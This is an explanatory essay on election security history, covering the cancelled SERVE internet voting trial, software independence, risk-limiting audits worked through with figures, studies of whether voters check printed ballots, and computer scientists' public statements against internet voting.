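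SERVE's defenders replied that the trial was tiny, since its 100,000 votes would have been about a tenth of a percent of the roughly 100 million cast in 2000. But a single state can decide a presidential election, and George W. Bush had won Florida that year by 537 votes. The Department of Defense itself observed that some participating states were battlegrounds where a few ballots might decide the result. The Pentagon's two aims also conflicted, because any trial large enough to measure the benefits of internet voting could change an election.

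### Why an uneventful trial would prove little

Jefferson and colleagues warned that SERVE might appear to work flawlessly in 2004, that most people would take this as strong evidence that it was secure, and that the Pentagon would then expand it or vendors would sell it elsewhere. But if a successful attack could go unnoticed, the absence of visible problems would be little evidence that no attack had occurred.

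The value of an uneventful trial as evidence therefore depends on how likely officials are to notice an attack. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an attacker will alter votes in the trial. If officials would notice 90 percent of such attacks, a trial with no sign of trouble should lower that estimate to about 2 percent. If they would notice only 10 percent, it should lower the estimate only to about 18 percent. The critics thought SERVE was close to the second case.

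The Pentagon's evaluators had some good ideas for improving their chances of noticing an attack. They considered using Windows computers with different levels of protection to visit local candidates' websites, and recording what malicious software the computers picked up. They also wanted to enroll fictitious voters whom the system could not distinguish from real ones. If the count did not match the ballots these voters had cast, the evaluators would know something had gone wrong.

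Secret test voters could have exposed a broad attack. If someone had altered one ballot in a hundred at random, 300 test voters would have had about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one change. They would have been much less likely to catch an attack aimed at a particular group, such as the staff of one military base. The evaluators admitted that they did not know how many test voters they needed, or whether election officials would allow test ballots to be mixed with real ones. So the critics were right about the trial the Pentagon was ready to run, though the Pentagon could have learned something from a trial with better monitoring.

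Even good monitoring in 2004 would not have shown whether the system was safe to expand. The authors expected attacks to be more likely later, because attackers would have more time to prepare and more votes to gain. Accenture objected that nobody had decided to expand the system. McLaughlin told Schwartz that Congress and the states would make that decision, and that the final system might look very different.

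Her point was technically correct, but the project's history supported the critics. Congress had ordered SERVE although the office that ran the 2000 pilot had not recommended it. The number of voters was to rise from 84 in the pilot to 100,000. Before SERVE had taken any votes, people in Michigan were citing its existence to justify internet voting in the state's Democratic caucuses.

### An impossible task for any builder

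The four made a point of praising the people behind SERVE. They wrote that the Pentagon's staff and Accenture had known about the problems all along and worked on them skillfully, and that another team could not have done better. They said the Pentagon had taken on "an essentially impossible task". The praise was fair, and it also ruled out an obvious response, hiring a better contractor and trying again.

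The researchers were perhaps too generous about the project's management. In its own account, the Department of Defense admitted that the project had been too ambitious for the time available and recommended that a future one start small, in a few states and a non-presidential election. It also wanted closer control over software development. But even a well-run project would have depended on the security of voters' home computers.

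Finally, they recommended that the Pentagon wait until both the internet and home computers had been fundamentally redesigned, or until "some other unforeseen security breakthroughs" appeared. Supporters of SERVE could reasonably complain that no project would ever meet this condition. The researchers partly answered this complaint by setting a more modest standard, that a new system should be as secure as existing absentee voting and add no new or larger risks. But they did not say how anyone would show that a future system met that standard.

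The burden of waiting would fall on overseas voters. By the government's figures, 20 to 29 percent of them either could not get an absentee ballot in 2000 or did not receive it in time. The researchers acknowledged that these voters needed more help and suggested starting with kiosks, which would not depend on the internet or on unsecured home computers. The Pentagon had already passed over kiosks after the pilot because it would have needed so many, and SERVE's designers also thought kiosks would be a more obvious target for attackers than home computers spread across the world.

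### The objections

The Pentagon's spokesman, Glenn Flood, called the critique a "minority report" because only four of the ten reviewers had signed it. His objection was reasonable, since the department had assembled people with different views to get a balanced assessment, and one faction had published before the group finished. Rubin replied that the four were the only members who had attended both three-day briefings. He and Simons also said that the others had not contributed because the report dealt with areas outside their expertise. There was no majority report. A head count was also an odd way to judge whether software could change a vote unseen, especially since SERVE's own staff agreed that it could.

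McLaughlin said that Accenture had contacted the other six reviewers and that five of them would not recommend shutting SERVE down. If so, five of the ten reviewers were against stopping the project and four were in favor of stopping it. This is quite plausible, as at least two of the other six defended the project or criticised the report in public. But the claim came from the contractor, which didn't name the five or give their reasons. They could have accepted every flaw the report listed and still thought the trial worth the risk.

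Ted Selker of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the six, disagreed with his colleagues' focus on security. He told Schwartz that mistakes in registration databases, badly designed ballots and poor procedures at polling places were more pressing, and that every voting machine he had seen had vulnerabilities. The figures for military and overseas voters strongly supported him. Some of these voters were certainly losing their votes to errors and slow mail, while an attack on SERVE was only a possibility. In the Pentagon's survey after the 2000 election, 73 percent of the local officials who responded had received at least one application with a missing or inadequate home address. SERVE would have rejected an incomplete form immediately.

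This argument has two weaknesses. An attacker takes votes from one side on purpose, while ordinary mistakes affect supporters of every candidate, though not always evenly. SERVE could also have prevented most of the errors without accepting votes over the internet, because a website can check an application or deliver a blank ballot while the voter still returns the marked one by mail. The only benefit that required electronic return was speed, which mattered because some mailed ballots would arrive too late. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had found that almost two-thirds of disqualified absentee ballots had arrived after the deadline.

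Michael Alvarez, also among the six, argued for letting the experiment run. In The Christian Science Monitor's *New reports cast doubt on Internet voting*, he pointed out that overseas Americans were among the most disenfranchised voters. He said the trial would test accessibility, accuracy and ease of use as well as security, with a tiny fraction of the electorate. McLaughlin added that without experiments nobody would learn how to help these voters. This is a serious argument, because a mock election can test whether people understand the screens but not whether more soldiers would succeed in voting.

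SERVE might not have shown this either. The Department of Defense reported that many counties could not supply reliable figures on their overseas voters from 2000 or 2002, so the evaluators had little to compare the 2004 results with. A trial that risked real votes needed a better chance of answering its main question. Calling it an experiment also hid who was taking the risk. Volunteers can accept a risk to their own ballots, but if someone altered enough of them, the wrong candidate would take office for everybody.

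The Information Technology Association of America, which represented the industry, made a cruder version of the same case. Its president, Harris Miller, called the criticism "risk-averse thinking that would send agoraphobics running into the streets" in GovTech's *ITAA Attacks Critics of Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment*, and said SERVE would give soldiers the right they were fighting to defend. But in late January, two groups that spoke for overseas voters, Republicans Abroad and Democrats Abroad, recommended against using SERVE that year, which made it harder to present the critics as indifferent to the people the system was for.

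The most substantial objection was that mail ballots are open to tampering too. McLaughlin raised it with Government Executive, and the Department of Defense expanded on it by comparing mail voting and SERVE across thirteen threats. A postal worker can destroy a ballot, a spouse can forge a signature, and an officer can pressure a subordinate. SERVE would have addressed many of these problems, for example by notifying voters when their ballots arrived and letting some of them replace a ballot they had been forced to cast.

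But the department started its comparison from the weaknesses of mail and considered how SERVE would deal with each one. Malicious software on the voter's computer, the threat that worried the critics most, was not among the thirteen. Nor did the comparison show how many votes one attacker could change. In one entry the department said that stealing overseas ballots from the mail could hardly affect an American election, because so few of these voters live in any one country. That is a good argument for mail, but it does not apply to a central server that anyone in the world can reach. Elsewhere the department conceded that someone could block internet voting on a larger scale than voting by mail.

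### The cancellation

When the report came out, Flood told Schwartz that the department stood by SERVE and was going to use it. On January 30, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz signed a memo that kept it out of the November election. Work on testing and training soon stopped. A Pentagon spokeswoman announced that the department could not "ensure the legitimacy of the votes" and told Garamone that Wolfowitz would reconsider only if researchers could prove that the system would protect the integrity of the vote.

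According to the Department of Defense's internal account, Wolfowitz acted for a different reason. The four had publicly called for the project's end, which could undermine confidence in the system. The two reasons are compatible, since a system that cannot prove its results depends heavily on public trust. But in the public account, the critics persuaded the Pentagon that they were right, whereas in the internal one they made the system too controversial to use and may not have convinced the people who ran it.

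The rest of the account fits the internal version better, because its recommendations make sense only if whoever wrote them thought the task was possible. They include another series of trials, a public relations effort to explain "actual risks of the system, as opposed to perceived risks", and a board of election officials to act as a political buffer for the department.

The campaign also had advantages that it would not often have again. One official could stop SERVE everywhere, while opponents of paperless voting machines had to fight them state by state and county by county. No voter had yet used SERVE, and the critics had seen it because the Pentagon invited them to review it.

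The four published the journal version in October 2004, after the cancellation, because they expected to have to make their case again if someone proposed a similar program. Two years later, their *Internet Voting Revisited* (Jefferson, Rubin and colleagues, 2006) warned about security and identity theft in the Pentagon's Interim Voting Assistance System. Wolfowitz had cancelled the trial, but Congress's order to hold one stayed in force for another decade.

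## Paper ballots and audits as the alternative

The critics of SERVE could tell the Pentagon to wait, because military and overseas voters could still vote by mail. Counties replacing punch-card machines had federal money and upcoming elections, and they had to buy something, so anyone who advised them against touchscreen machines had to say what to buy instead.

In early 2003, Santa Clara County, California, was preparing to spend $20 million on touchscreens from Sequoia, another manufacturer. David Dill and several others testified against the purchase in January. Dill then began circulating a petition, which thousands of people have signed and Verified Voting still publishes as its *Resolution on Electronic Voting*. The signers asked officials to buy only machines that give voters a lasting record of their votes to check before casting them. They thought paper was the only proven way to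 do this.

The resolution named two kinds of equipment that counties could buy immediately. One was an optical scanner in each polling place, which reads ballots that voters mark by hand. A joint Caltech and MIT project had found that these scanners recorded voters' intentions most accurately and cost about the same per vote as touchscreens. The other was a touchscreen that prints a paper ballot, which might suit voters with disabilities better.

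Computers would still do the first count, but if it disagreed with the paper ballots, the paper would be the legal vote. Officials would recount enough of the ballots by hand to be likely to catch an error or fraud. The signers insisted on the recounts as well as the paper because paper ballots cannot correct a wrong count unless someone checks them.

### Software independence

Three years later, Ronald Rivest and John Wack of the federal standards agency NIST defined what the paper records were for. In *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (2006), they called a system software-independent if an unnoticed software fault, whether accidental or deliberate, cannot change who wins without leaving some way to detect the change.

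In a later version of the paper, Rivest (2008) suggested a way to apply the definition. If someone could secretly replace all the software in a voting system with their own and then steal an election without fear of detection, the system depends on its software.

A paperless machine fails this test. If a malicious program shows the voter "Smith" on the screen but stores a vote for Jones, a recount repeats the false total because the stored votes are the only record. With hand-marked ballots and a scanner, the program can still report the wrong total, but a hand count of the ballots will find the votes for Smith.

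SERVE would also have failed Rivest and Wack's test, because a hostile program on the voter's own computer could have changed the vote undetected. Printing the ballots at the election office, as the Pentagon's 2000 pilot did, would not have helped, because voters would not have seen the printouts. Besides paper, Rivest and Wack accepted some cryptographic systems that let voters check a coded record of their votes.

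They distinguished between detecting an error and correcting it. In a strongly software-independent system, officials can correct the result without rerunning the election, for example by counting the paper. If the paper can reveal a problem but has no legal standing as a ballot, the system is only weakly software-independent, and the remedy is a new election.

The definition gave critics a stronger argument against vendors than another list of bugs. Diebold's appeals to its newer software no longer mattered, because a system that depended on its software was unacceptable even if nobody had found a flaw in it. Rivest's maxim was "Verify the election results, not the voting system".

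Rivest judged a system by what it allows officials to check, so an election with paper ballots meets the definition even if no one audits it. He thought officials should always do an audit, but that a smaller one was enough when the winner's lead was large.

### A risk-limiting audit, worked through

Counting every ballot by hand is slow, and few officials want to do it for a race that nobody disputes. Philip Stark, a statistician at Berkeley, introduced a faster check in 2007, the risk-limiting audit. Officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by eye until the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner won. If the sample never does, they count all the ballots by hand, and that count replaces the reported one.

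The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a candidate who actually lost. With a 5 percent limit, an audit of a wrong result leads to a full hand count at least 95 times in 100. The limit does not mean the result has a 5 percent chance of being wrong.

In *BRAVO*, Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012) described a risk-limiting audit that needs only the paper ballots and the reported totals. If officials report 55 percent for Smith and 45 percent for Jones, the only candidates, the auditors start with a figure of 1. For each ballot they draw, they multiply the figure by twice the reported share of the candidate marked on it, which is 1.1 for Smith and 0.9 for Jones. They stop and confirm Smith's win when the figure reaches 1 divided by the risk limit, which is 20 for a 5 percent limit.

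If the first three ballots are for Smith, Smith and Jones, the figure goes to 1.10, then 1.21, then about 1.09. If the sample keeps matching the reported result, the figure grows like this:

| Ballots drawn | For Smith | For Jones | Running figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 45 | 1.65 |
| 200 | 110 | 90 | 2.72 |
| 400 | 220 | 180 | 7.41 |
| 600 | 330 | 270 | 20.2 |

The rule works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one dollar and, before each draw, bets a tenth of her money, at even odds, that the ballot will be for Smith. If the election was a tie, the game is fair, and her chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most one in 20. If Smith lost, she is more likely to lose each bet than win it, and her chance of reaching 20 dollars is lower. If Jones had won 55 to 45, she would typically have about a hundredth of a cent left after 600 ballots.

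Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2019), in *RAIRE*, give the formula for the average number of ballots the audit needs when the reported result is right:

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2s)}{p_w \ln(2s) + p_l \ln(2-2s)}$$

Here α is the risk limit, p_w and p_l are the winner's and loser's shares of all ballots, and s is the winner's share of the votes cast for those two candidates, which in this example equals p_w. The numerator is roughly how much the logarithm of the running figure has to increase, and the denominator is the average increase per ballot. With α = 0.05, p_w = 0.55 and p_l = 0.45, the numerator is 3.043 and the denominator is 0.00501, which gives about 608 ballots.

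*Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) uses a simpler approximation, 2 ln(1/α) divided by the square of the margin, which gives about 600 ballots for a 10-point margin.

Neither formula includes the number of voters. A random ballot from a pile of ten million is as informative as one from a pile of 100,000, provided that every ballot has the same chance of being drawn. In simulations by Ottoboni and colleagues, an audit of a contest with a 10-point margin needed a sample of about 2,000 ballots for a 90 percent chance of finishing in one round, whether voters cast 100,000, one million or ten million ballots.

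A closer race needs a larger sample because each ballot moves the running figure less and the winner's ballots outnumber the loser's by less. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the sample, and a 5-point margin requires about 2,400 ballots. A 1-point margin requires about 60,000, which is a small part of a large state's ballots but most of a county's. For a lead as small as Bush's in Florida in 2000, the formula calls for more draws than the state had ballots, so officials would have had to count them all. But across 255 state contests in presidential elections from 1992 to 2008, Lindeman and colleagues found a median expected sample of 307 ballots.

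These figures are averages, and the number of ballots an audit needs varies widely by chance. According to the online calculator *rlacalc*, about a quarter of audits finish after checking no more than 41 percent of the average number of ballots, or about 250 in this example. One in ten takes more than twice the average, and one in a hundred more than four times. An audit can also require unnecessary counting when the winner is right but the reported margin is too large. If Smith really won by 52 to 48, the running figure would tend to drift down, and officials would probably have to count every ballot to confirm her win.

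The draw has to be hard to rig. Verified Voting (2020) published the procedure for a pilot audit in Orange County, California, in June 2018. Staff listed where every ballot was and weighed each batch of scanned ballots on a precision scale to avoid relying on the scanner's count of the sheets. At a public meeting, people would roll a ten-sided die 20 times to produce a number, and software would use it to generate the list of ballots to pull. Nobody could know the list before the roll, but anyone with the number could check it afterward. Four teams then read the ballots, and the rules called for a full hand count if 1,000 draws were not enough.

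Some scanners keep an electronic record of each ballot, which auditors can compare with the paper. They then need to check fewer ballots because they can see whether the machine read each one correctly. Without such records, officials often have to recount whole batches. Georgia's 2022 audit covered more than 231,000 ballot cards, and Stark (2023) calculated that a newer method of his would have needed about 1,300.

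### Objections to paper

Ted Selker, the MIT researcher who had disagreed with the SERVE critics' focus on security, thought paper trails were a mistake. *Security Vulnerabilities and Problems with VVPT* (Selker and Goler, 2004) is mainly about touchscreens with an attached printer, where the voter checks a paper strip behind glass. The printers can jam or run out of ink, and heat can ruin the thermal paper many use. Los Angeles County had 2.2 million voters in a day, so even a rare fault would affect many people.

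Printer jams are a good argument against attaching printers to touchscreens, but a weak one against ballots that voters mark by hand. A jam is also easy to notice, unlike a changed vote in a paperless machine.

Paper can also go missing. In October 2003, Los Angeles County mislaid a ballot box for several hours, until someone found it behind a door in the polling place at two in the morning. In San Francisco that autumn, some poll workers moved ballots through the streets in shopping carts. An audit cannot make up for careless handling. If someone has swapped the ballots in a box, the auditors will confirm the swapped ones. Before an audit, officials therefore have to check the seals, the records of who handled each box, and whether the number of ballots matches the number of voters. The critics' best reply is again that tampering with paper is hard to do on a large scale, since a thief has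 to reach the boxes one at a time.

Selker and Goler also doubted that people could count paper accurately enough to check a computer, and asked which total officials should believe when the two differ. Dill's resolution had already favoured the paper total. Risk-limiting audits, which came later, mostly resolve the doubt about accuracy, because auditors need to read only a few hundred ballots correctly, not count a million exactly.

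As an alternative, Selker and Goler proposed pulling machines out of service at random on election day and casting known votes on them, a method called parallel testing. Rivest and Wack replied that this can reveal a fault without showing whether the fault changed the result, and that the only remedy would be to vote again. Rivest added that a voter working with the attacker could signal to the program that a real election was under way, so that it would cheat only then.

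The objection that has held up best is that voters do not check the paper. When Wilton, Connecticut, tried a paper trail in November 2003, poll workers had to prompt virtually every voter to find and check the printout. Selker and Goler imagined a program that changes one vote in 75 in both the electronic record and the printout. If a third of the affected voters noticed, that would be about two people in a precinct of 500. Each would probably blame the printer or themselves and ask for a new printout. The program would print that one correctly, removing the evidence.

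Selker also tested voters in a laboratory, where only 17 percent noticed changes between the screen and the printout. In *Review of "An Active Approach to Voting Verification"*, Ellen Theisen of the advocacy group VotersUnite.Org argued that an MIT study by Selker and his student Sharon Cohen had four fundamental flaws, any one of which was enough to discredit its conclusions. But later experiments by researchers who favoured paper produced similar results.

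### Who should mark the ballot

Those experiments used ballot-marking devices, touchscreen computers that print a paper ballot for the voter to review and take to a scanner. They became popular as a replacement for paperless machines, partly because of complaints about the attached printers. Voters with disabilities had long used them before Georgia, South Carolina and Los Angeles County bought them for all voters.

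In 2019, J. Alex Halderman's group at Michigan set up mock polling places in two Ann Arbor libraries. Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues describe the study in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* The team bought old Diebold touchscreens on eBay and converted them into ballot-marking devices that changed one race on every printout. The 241 participants were told that the study was about how easy a new machine was to use, and then voted on 13 races from the city's 2018 ballot.

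Of the 91 people who received no special prompting, 40 percent looked at the printout for at least two seconds and 6.6 percent told a poll worker that something was wrong. A sign above the scanner made no measurable difference, and 11 of the 30 people in that group did not notice it. Reminders from poll workers after the ballot printed raised reporting to 14 percent. The most effective method was to give people a written list of candidates to vote for and then ask them at the scanner whether they had reviewed each choice. In that group, 18 of 21 reported the error.

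The team also worked out what these rates mean for a close election. In a polling place with 1,000 voters and a one-point margin, or ten votes, an attacker has to switch five votes that voters don't correct. If voters correct 20 percent of the misprints, the attacker has to change about six ballots, and officials receive an average of 1.25 complaints. If voters correct 80 percent, the attacker has to change 25 ballots, and officials receive 20 complaints. At the 6.6 percent reporting rate, the same arithmetic gives about one complaint for every three polling places.

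Voters at a real polling place also paid little attention to the printout, though they had more reason to take care than library visitors in a mock election. Richard DeMillo, Robert Kadel and Marilyn Marks watched these voters and found that half did not inspect the printout and the rest looked at it for an average of 3.9 seconds, on a ballot with 18 contests, according to Andrew Appel of Princeton in *Why voters should mark ballots by hand*.

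Voters can check their printed ballots, at least when they are required to. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020) of Rice University ran a mock election with 108 participants and concluded that most voters can find changed votes but do not look. A later experiment by Kortum, Byrne and colleagues, reported in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, required participants to compare the printout with the list they had voted from. The participants made four errors in 1,440 contests.

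Rivest classed ballot-marking devices as software-independent on the assumption that enough voters would notice a misprint, and suggested more voter education if they did not. The experiments suggest that too few voters notice without prompting, and that a written list helps much more than general advice. The Michigan groups with lists were small, though, and some participants ignored the list and voted as they liked. Most of them missed the error.

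Critics of ballot-marking devices pointed out that a risk-limiting audit compares the reported result with the paper, so it will confirm the wrong winner if the machine printed the wrong votes and nobody objected. Even a voter who notices a misprint cannot prove that she did not touch the wrong name. In the Michigan study's survey, 44 people reported that a vote had changed, and five of them thought it might have been their own mistake. If many voters did complain, officials could not tell from the paper which other ballots were wrong. Bernhard and colleagues therefore advised jurisdictions to prefer hand-marked ballots until someone shows that voters check the printed ones in real elections.

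Dan Wallach of Rice, who had helped expose flaws in Diebold's software in 2003, disagreed. *On the security of ballot marking devices* (Wallach, 2019) argued that officials could gain confidence in their machines through reasonable auditing procedures and so keep the benefits of the devices, which offer audio and several languages and can stop a voter from choosing too many candidates. People who mark ballots by hand also make mistakes, and scanners sometimes misread or reject their marks. Stark doubted that any testing could rule out a program that cheats selectively. Rivest had made much the same complaint about parallel testing.

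Some attacks on these devices are easier to catch than others. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2022) distinguished two kinds. One makes the barcode disagree with the printed text. Some scanners count from the barcode, which voters cannot read, but auditors who read the text will find the mismatch. The other changes the text itself, and only the voter can catch it.

The critics seem to have the better argument about elections where everyone uses ballot-marking devices. If only a few voters use them, an attacker has far fewer votes to change, and the devices still serve the people who need them. Most researchers now favour this arrangement, though it is not ideal for blind voters, who may need other software to read the printout to them. Rivest and Wack conceded in 2006 that a system could be software-independent for most voters but not for blind voters.

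Election offices have adopted paper much more fully than they have followed this advice about how to mark it. In *United in Security*, Adler, McIsaac and colleagues (2026) expected 96 percent of voters in 2026 to have a paper trail they could check. Gibson (2026) reported for Axios in October, in *The real election tech vulnerabilities in 2026*, that Louisiana was the last state using paperless machines statewide on election day. But about 23 percent of registered voters lived in places where all in-person voters had to use a ballot-marking device.

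Audits have spread too, but only a minority of states routinely do risk-limiting ones. Adler and colleagues counted 49 states that do some form of audit after an election. Some of these audits check a fixed share of the ballots, which can be more than necessary in a landslide and far too little in a close race. Colorado was the first state to do risk-limiting audits statewide, in 2017, and Rhode Island passed a law that year requiring them from 2020.

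## How the experts agreed and spoke in public

When David Dill and others testified against Santa Clara County's touchscreen voting machines in January 2003, the county supervisors could not easily tell whether the witnesses spoke for computer scientists in general. Some vendors and government officials called paperless machines reliable, and the Johns Hopkins study of Diebold's code would not come out for another six months. Dill's petition gave the supervisors some idea of how widely other computer scientists shared his view.

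Eighty-eight computer scientists and technologists had signed the statement shortly before Santa Clara County's supervisors met on January 31, according to Government Technology's *Computerized Voting Systems Pose Unacceptable Risks*. The county was one of nine in California under court order to replace punch cards by March 2004. The signers wanted voting machines to be certified only if they produced a record that voters could check. Nearly one in five precincts nationwide already had paperless touchscreens, so the signers also asked officials to replace or modify the machines in use.

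The resolution was a single paragraph that did not mention paper, which Dill recommended only in the accompanying explanation. Leaving paper out probably made it easier for cryptographers who hoped to replace paper one day to sign. Signers did not need to have seen a Sequoia machine, because they were endorsing the general claim that no combination of design review, inspection and testing could show that a paperless machine counted correctly. Their signatures therefore added no new evidence about any product.

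In *Computer Scientists' Campaign for Trustworthy E-Voting*, Edward Felten of Princeton asked his blog's readers to sign the petition, and within about a year more than 1,600 technologists had signed. Dill later founded Verified Voting, which took over the petition and still tracks which states allow internet voting. In June 2005 he told a Senate committee that 22 states required paper ballots that voters could verify and that another 16 were considering the requirement.

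In *Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration*, Dill (2005) also explained the problem without referring to computers. Suppose voters had to dictate their choices to scribes and could not see what the scribes wrote. Few people would accept this, however honest the scribes seemed. Letting voters read the page or write it themselves would fix the problem.

### What the statements claimed

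Several professional bodies and groups of experts issued statements over the next two decades. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional organisation in computing, approved one on August 25, 2004, which Grove (2004) explained to members in *ACM Statement on Voting Systems*. The statement covered electronic voting in general and recommended that each voter be able to inspect "a physical (for example, paper) record".

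In 2008, Dill wrote a statement specifically about internet voting, Verified Voting's *Computer Technologists Statement on Internet Voting*. Democrats Abroad had held an internet primary that year, and Okaloosa County, Florida, and the state of Alabama planned to use internet voting in the general election. In the accompanying questions and answers, Dill denied that it was "an anti-internet voting statement" and pointed out that some signers were developing internet voting methods themselves.

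The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, convened a committee on election security that included Ronald Rivest and Josh Benaloh, another specialist in verifiable voting. The committee's report, *Securing the Vote* (2018), advised against returning marked ballots over the internet. The committee considered cryptographic checks on the count necessary but not sufficient for secure internet voting, and wanted officials to try them first in elections with paper ballots.

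In April 2020, when election officials were looking for alternatives to crowded polling places because of the pandemic, Michael Fernandez, James Hendler and representatives of six other organisations wrote to governors and state election directors (Fernandez and Hendler, 2020). Fernandez ran a policy centre at the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), and Hendler chaired the ACM's US policy committee. They attached a longer letter signed by 45 individuals.

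The fifth group, which had 13 members, met at the University of California, Berkeley. *Working Group Statement on Developing Standards for Internet Ballot Return* (Alvarez, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) gives its conclusions. In January 2026, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections*, a letter from 21 computer scientists.

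| Date | Who | Claim | What would change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | The ACM's council | Voters should be able to inspect a physical record of their vote (Grove) | No conditions given, though any permanent physical record would do, not only paper |
| 2008 | Dill and 35 other listed signers | Internet voting faces "serious, potentially insurmountable, technical challenges" (Verified Voting) | Solutions to five listed problems, followed by a public debate |
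| 2018 | A National Academies committee | "No known technology" guarantees a secret, secure and verifiable internet ballot (National Academies) | "Very robust guarantees of security and verifiability", including better defences against malicious software and floods of traffic |
| April 2020 | 45 people, mostly academics and heads of advocacy groups | Internet voting is not secure, "nor will it be in the foreseeable future" (Fernandez and Hendler) | No conditions of their own, though they quoted those of the National Academies |
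| December 2022 | The 13 members of the Berkeley group | Drafting "responsible standards" is infeasible "at this time" (Alvarez and colleagues) | Progress on malicious software, floods of traffic, digital identification and large-scale attacks |
| January 2026 | 21 computer scientists | "No known or foreseeable technology" can make internet voting safe (Princeton CITP) | A system that stands up to scrutiny in peer-reviewed research |

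### "Not yet" and "not in the foreseeable future"

Saying "no foreseeable technology" instead of "no known technology" adds a forecast to a claim that anyone can test by examining existing systems. Experts started with the weaker claim, about the present. David Cheney, who led the 2000 workshop's study, said "we're not ready for it" in Pew's *Experts Say Internet Voting Will Have to Wait* (2001). Critics still wrote "at this time" some years after Dill's 2008 statement, when the Oscars' organisers let Academy members vote online and 11 people signed Verified Voting's *Statement on the Dangers of Internet Voting in Public Elections*.

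By 2020 the critics' letters had become firmer, but the wording of panels with a broader membership had not. The Berkeley group still wrote "at this time" in 2022. Rivest was on both panels and signed the 2020 and 2026 letters, so the difference probably reflects purpose more than changing opinions. Panel members had to find wording they could all accept, while the critics writing to governors during the pandemic had to make sure they did not read "not yet" as permission for a small trial.

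Each wording has a drawback. "Not yet" lets every new vendor announce that the time has come. "Not in the foreseeable future" avoids this problem, but the critics then have to defend a forecast, and they may be tempted to claim an authority's backing for it. Fernandez and Hendler told governors that their claims reflected the findings of the National Academies, among others, but the Academies had written only that secure internet voting would "likely not be feasible in the near future". The attached letter quoted the Academies' recommendation in full, so nobody who read it would have been misled, though a vendor could fairly have complained about the summary.

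Hilarie Orman, a computer scientist, challenged the forecast in a 2019 column for the ACM's magazine, "Online Voting: We Can Do It! (We Have To)". She proposed relying on security chips in voters' devices and thought the necessary parts could be ready by 2024 and widespread by 2028. Andrew Appel of Princeton objected that a security chip only moves the voter's trust to whichever company holds its signing key, and that researchers were still finding holes in the chips after 20 years. Orman replied in their published exchange, *You Can Publish It!*, that "no research proves that online voting a priori defies security principles".

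She was right that nobody had proved it impossible. But an election office needs a system that works, and the lack of such a proof does not provide one. Two years after the first date Orman gave, the signers of the 2026 letter still knew of no such system. The forecast has held up so far because election officials still do not control voters' computers and phones.

Dill's 2008 statement seems the most useful of the six to someone trying to build a system, because it lists what the system would have to do. For example, it would have to produce a correct result even if some voters' computers contained malicious software, and stop insiders as well as outsiders from changing votes unnoticed. The 2026 condition, which is roughly "show us a peer-reviewed paper", is good advice for an official who cannot judge a design alone, but it doesn't tell an engineer what the system must do.

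The Berkeley group's experience suggests that agreeing on conditions in advance may not settle much. StateScoop's *UC Berkeley group to study future of mobile voting* reported that the group planned to develop guidelines for using the technology. Bradley Tusk, a former political adviser to Uber who wants every American to be able to vote by phone, funded the group through his foundation. The foundation had said the developers of its own voting product would follow the group's recommendations, according to Common Cause's *New Berkeley Report Prompts Call*. The group concluded that it could not write responsible standards, but Tusk's organisation continued, and in November 2025 it released the software that the 21 computer scientists criticised two months later.

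### How much the signatures show

A petition's signatures show how many experts support it but not what share of the field they make up, because people who disagree usually do nothing. The ACM got a better measure by polling its members, and 95 percent of the nearly 4,600 who answered supported its statement. But people chose whether to answer, and many more members did not. In 2005 Dill told the Senate that 95 percent of the ACM's "membership" agreed, which was a stronger claim than the poll supported.

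Of the 21 people who signed in 2026, 12 had signed the 2020 letter. Eight of those 12 had also signed in 2008: Appel, Dill, J. Alex Halderman, David Jefferson, Rivest, Barbara Simons, Douglas Jones of the University of Iowa and the security writer Bruce Schneier. The signers relied partly on one another's research. A signer wrote or co-wrote six of the 29 references in the 2020 letter.

This is not very surprising, since few people have taken voting systems apart and the same ones are likely to write the papers and the letters. But officials should treat the 45 signatures as closer to the considered opinion of one well-informed group than to 45 independent judgements. New members, such as the Australian cryptographer Vanessa Teague, have joined that group over the years.

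A small group with varied views can provide better evidence than a larger, more uniform one. The Berkeley panel included former election officials, the long-standing critics Rivest and Jeremy Epstein, and the political scientist Michael Alvarez, who in 2004 had wanted the Pentagon to go ahead with SERVE. The panel's sponsor hoped for usable standards, but the members concluded that they could not write any. The Pentagon had been able to dismiss the four SERVE critics as a minority of its reviewers, but that objection did not apply to the Berkeley panel.

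Election officials and people with disabilities had little part in the critics' letters. Mark Ritchie, a former Minnesota secretary of state, signed in 2020, but almost all the other signers that year were academics, technologists or advocates. All 21 signers in 2026 were computer scientists or statisticians. Such a group is reasonable for judging whether software is secure, but less so for deciding how to weigh security against the difficulty some people have in voting at all. The 2008 signers had acknowledged that this decision was not purely technical.

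Agreement among computer scientists also did not guarantee support from groups that might have seemed natural allies. The national League of Women Voters defended paperless machines and lobbied members of Congress to withdraw support from a bill requiring voter-verified paper ballots. Simons, a member of the League's Palo Alto branch, answered the national League's arguments point by point in *A Response To the League of Women Voters of the United States*.

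A few specialists disagreed about paper. Ted Selker of MIT had done so since 2004, and the computer scientist Michael Shamos was still arguing in 2008 that paper trails were a bad idea. Eugene Spafford of Purdue replied in a mailing-list message (2008) that Shamos had picked badly designed printers as his examples, and that the ACM had never insisted on paper and would accept any lasting record a voter could check.

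William Adler of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in NPR's *Voting online is very risky* (2023) that basically every election security expert opposed having "lots of people" vote online. NPR first reported that experts unanimously opposed internet voting, then corrected the story because some accept it in very limited circumstances.

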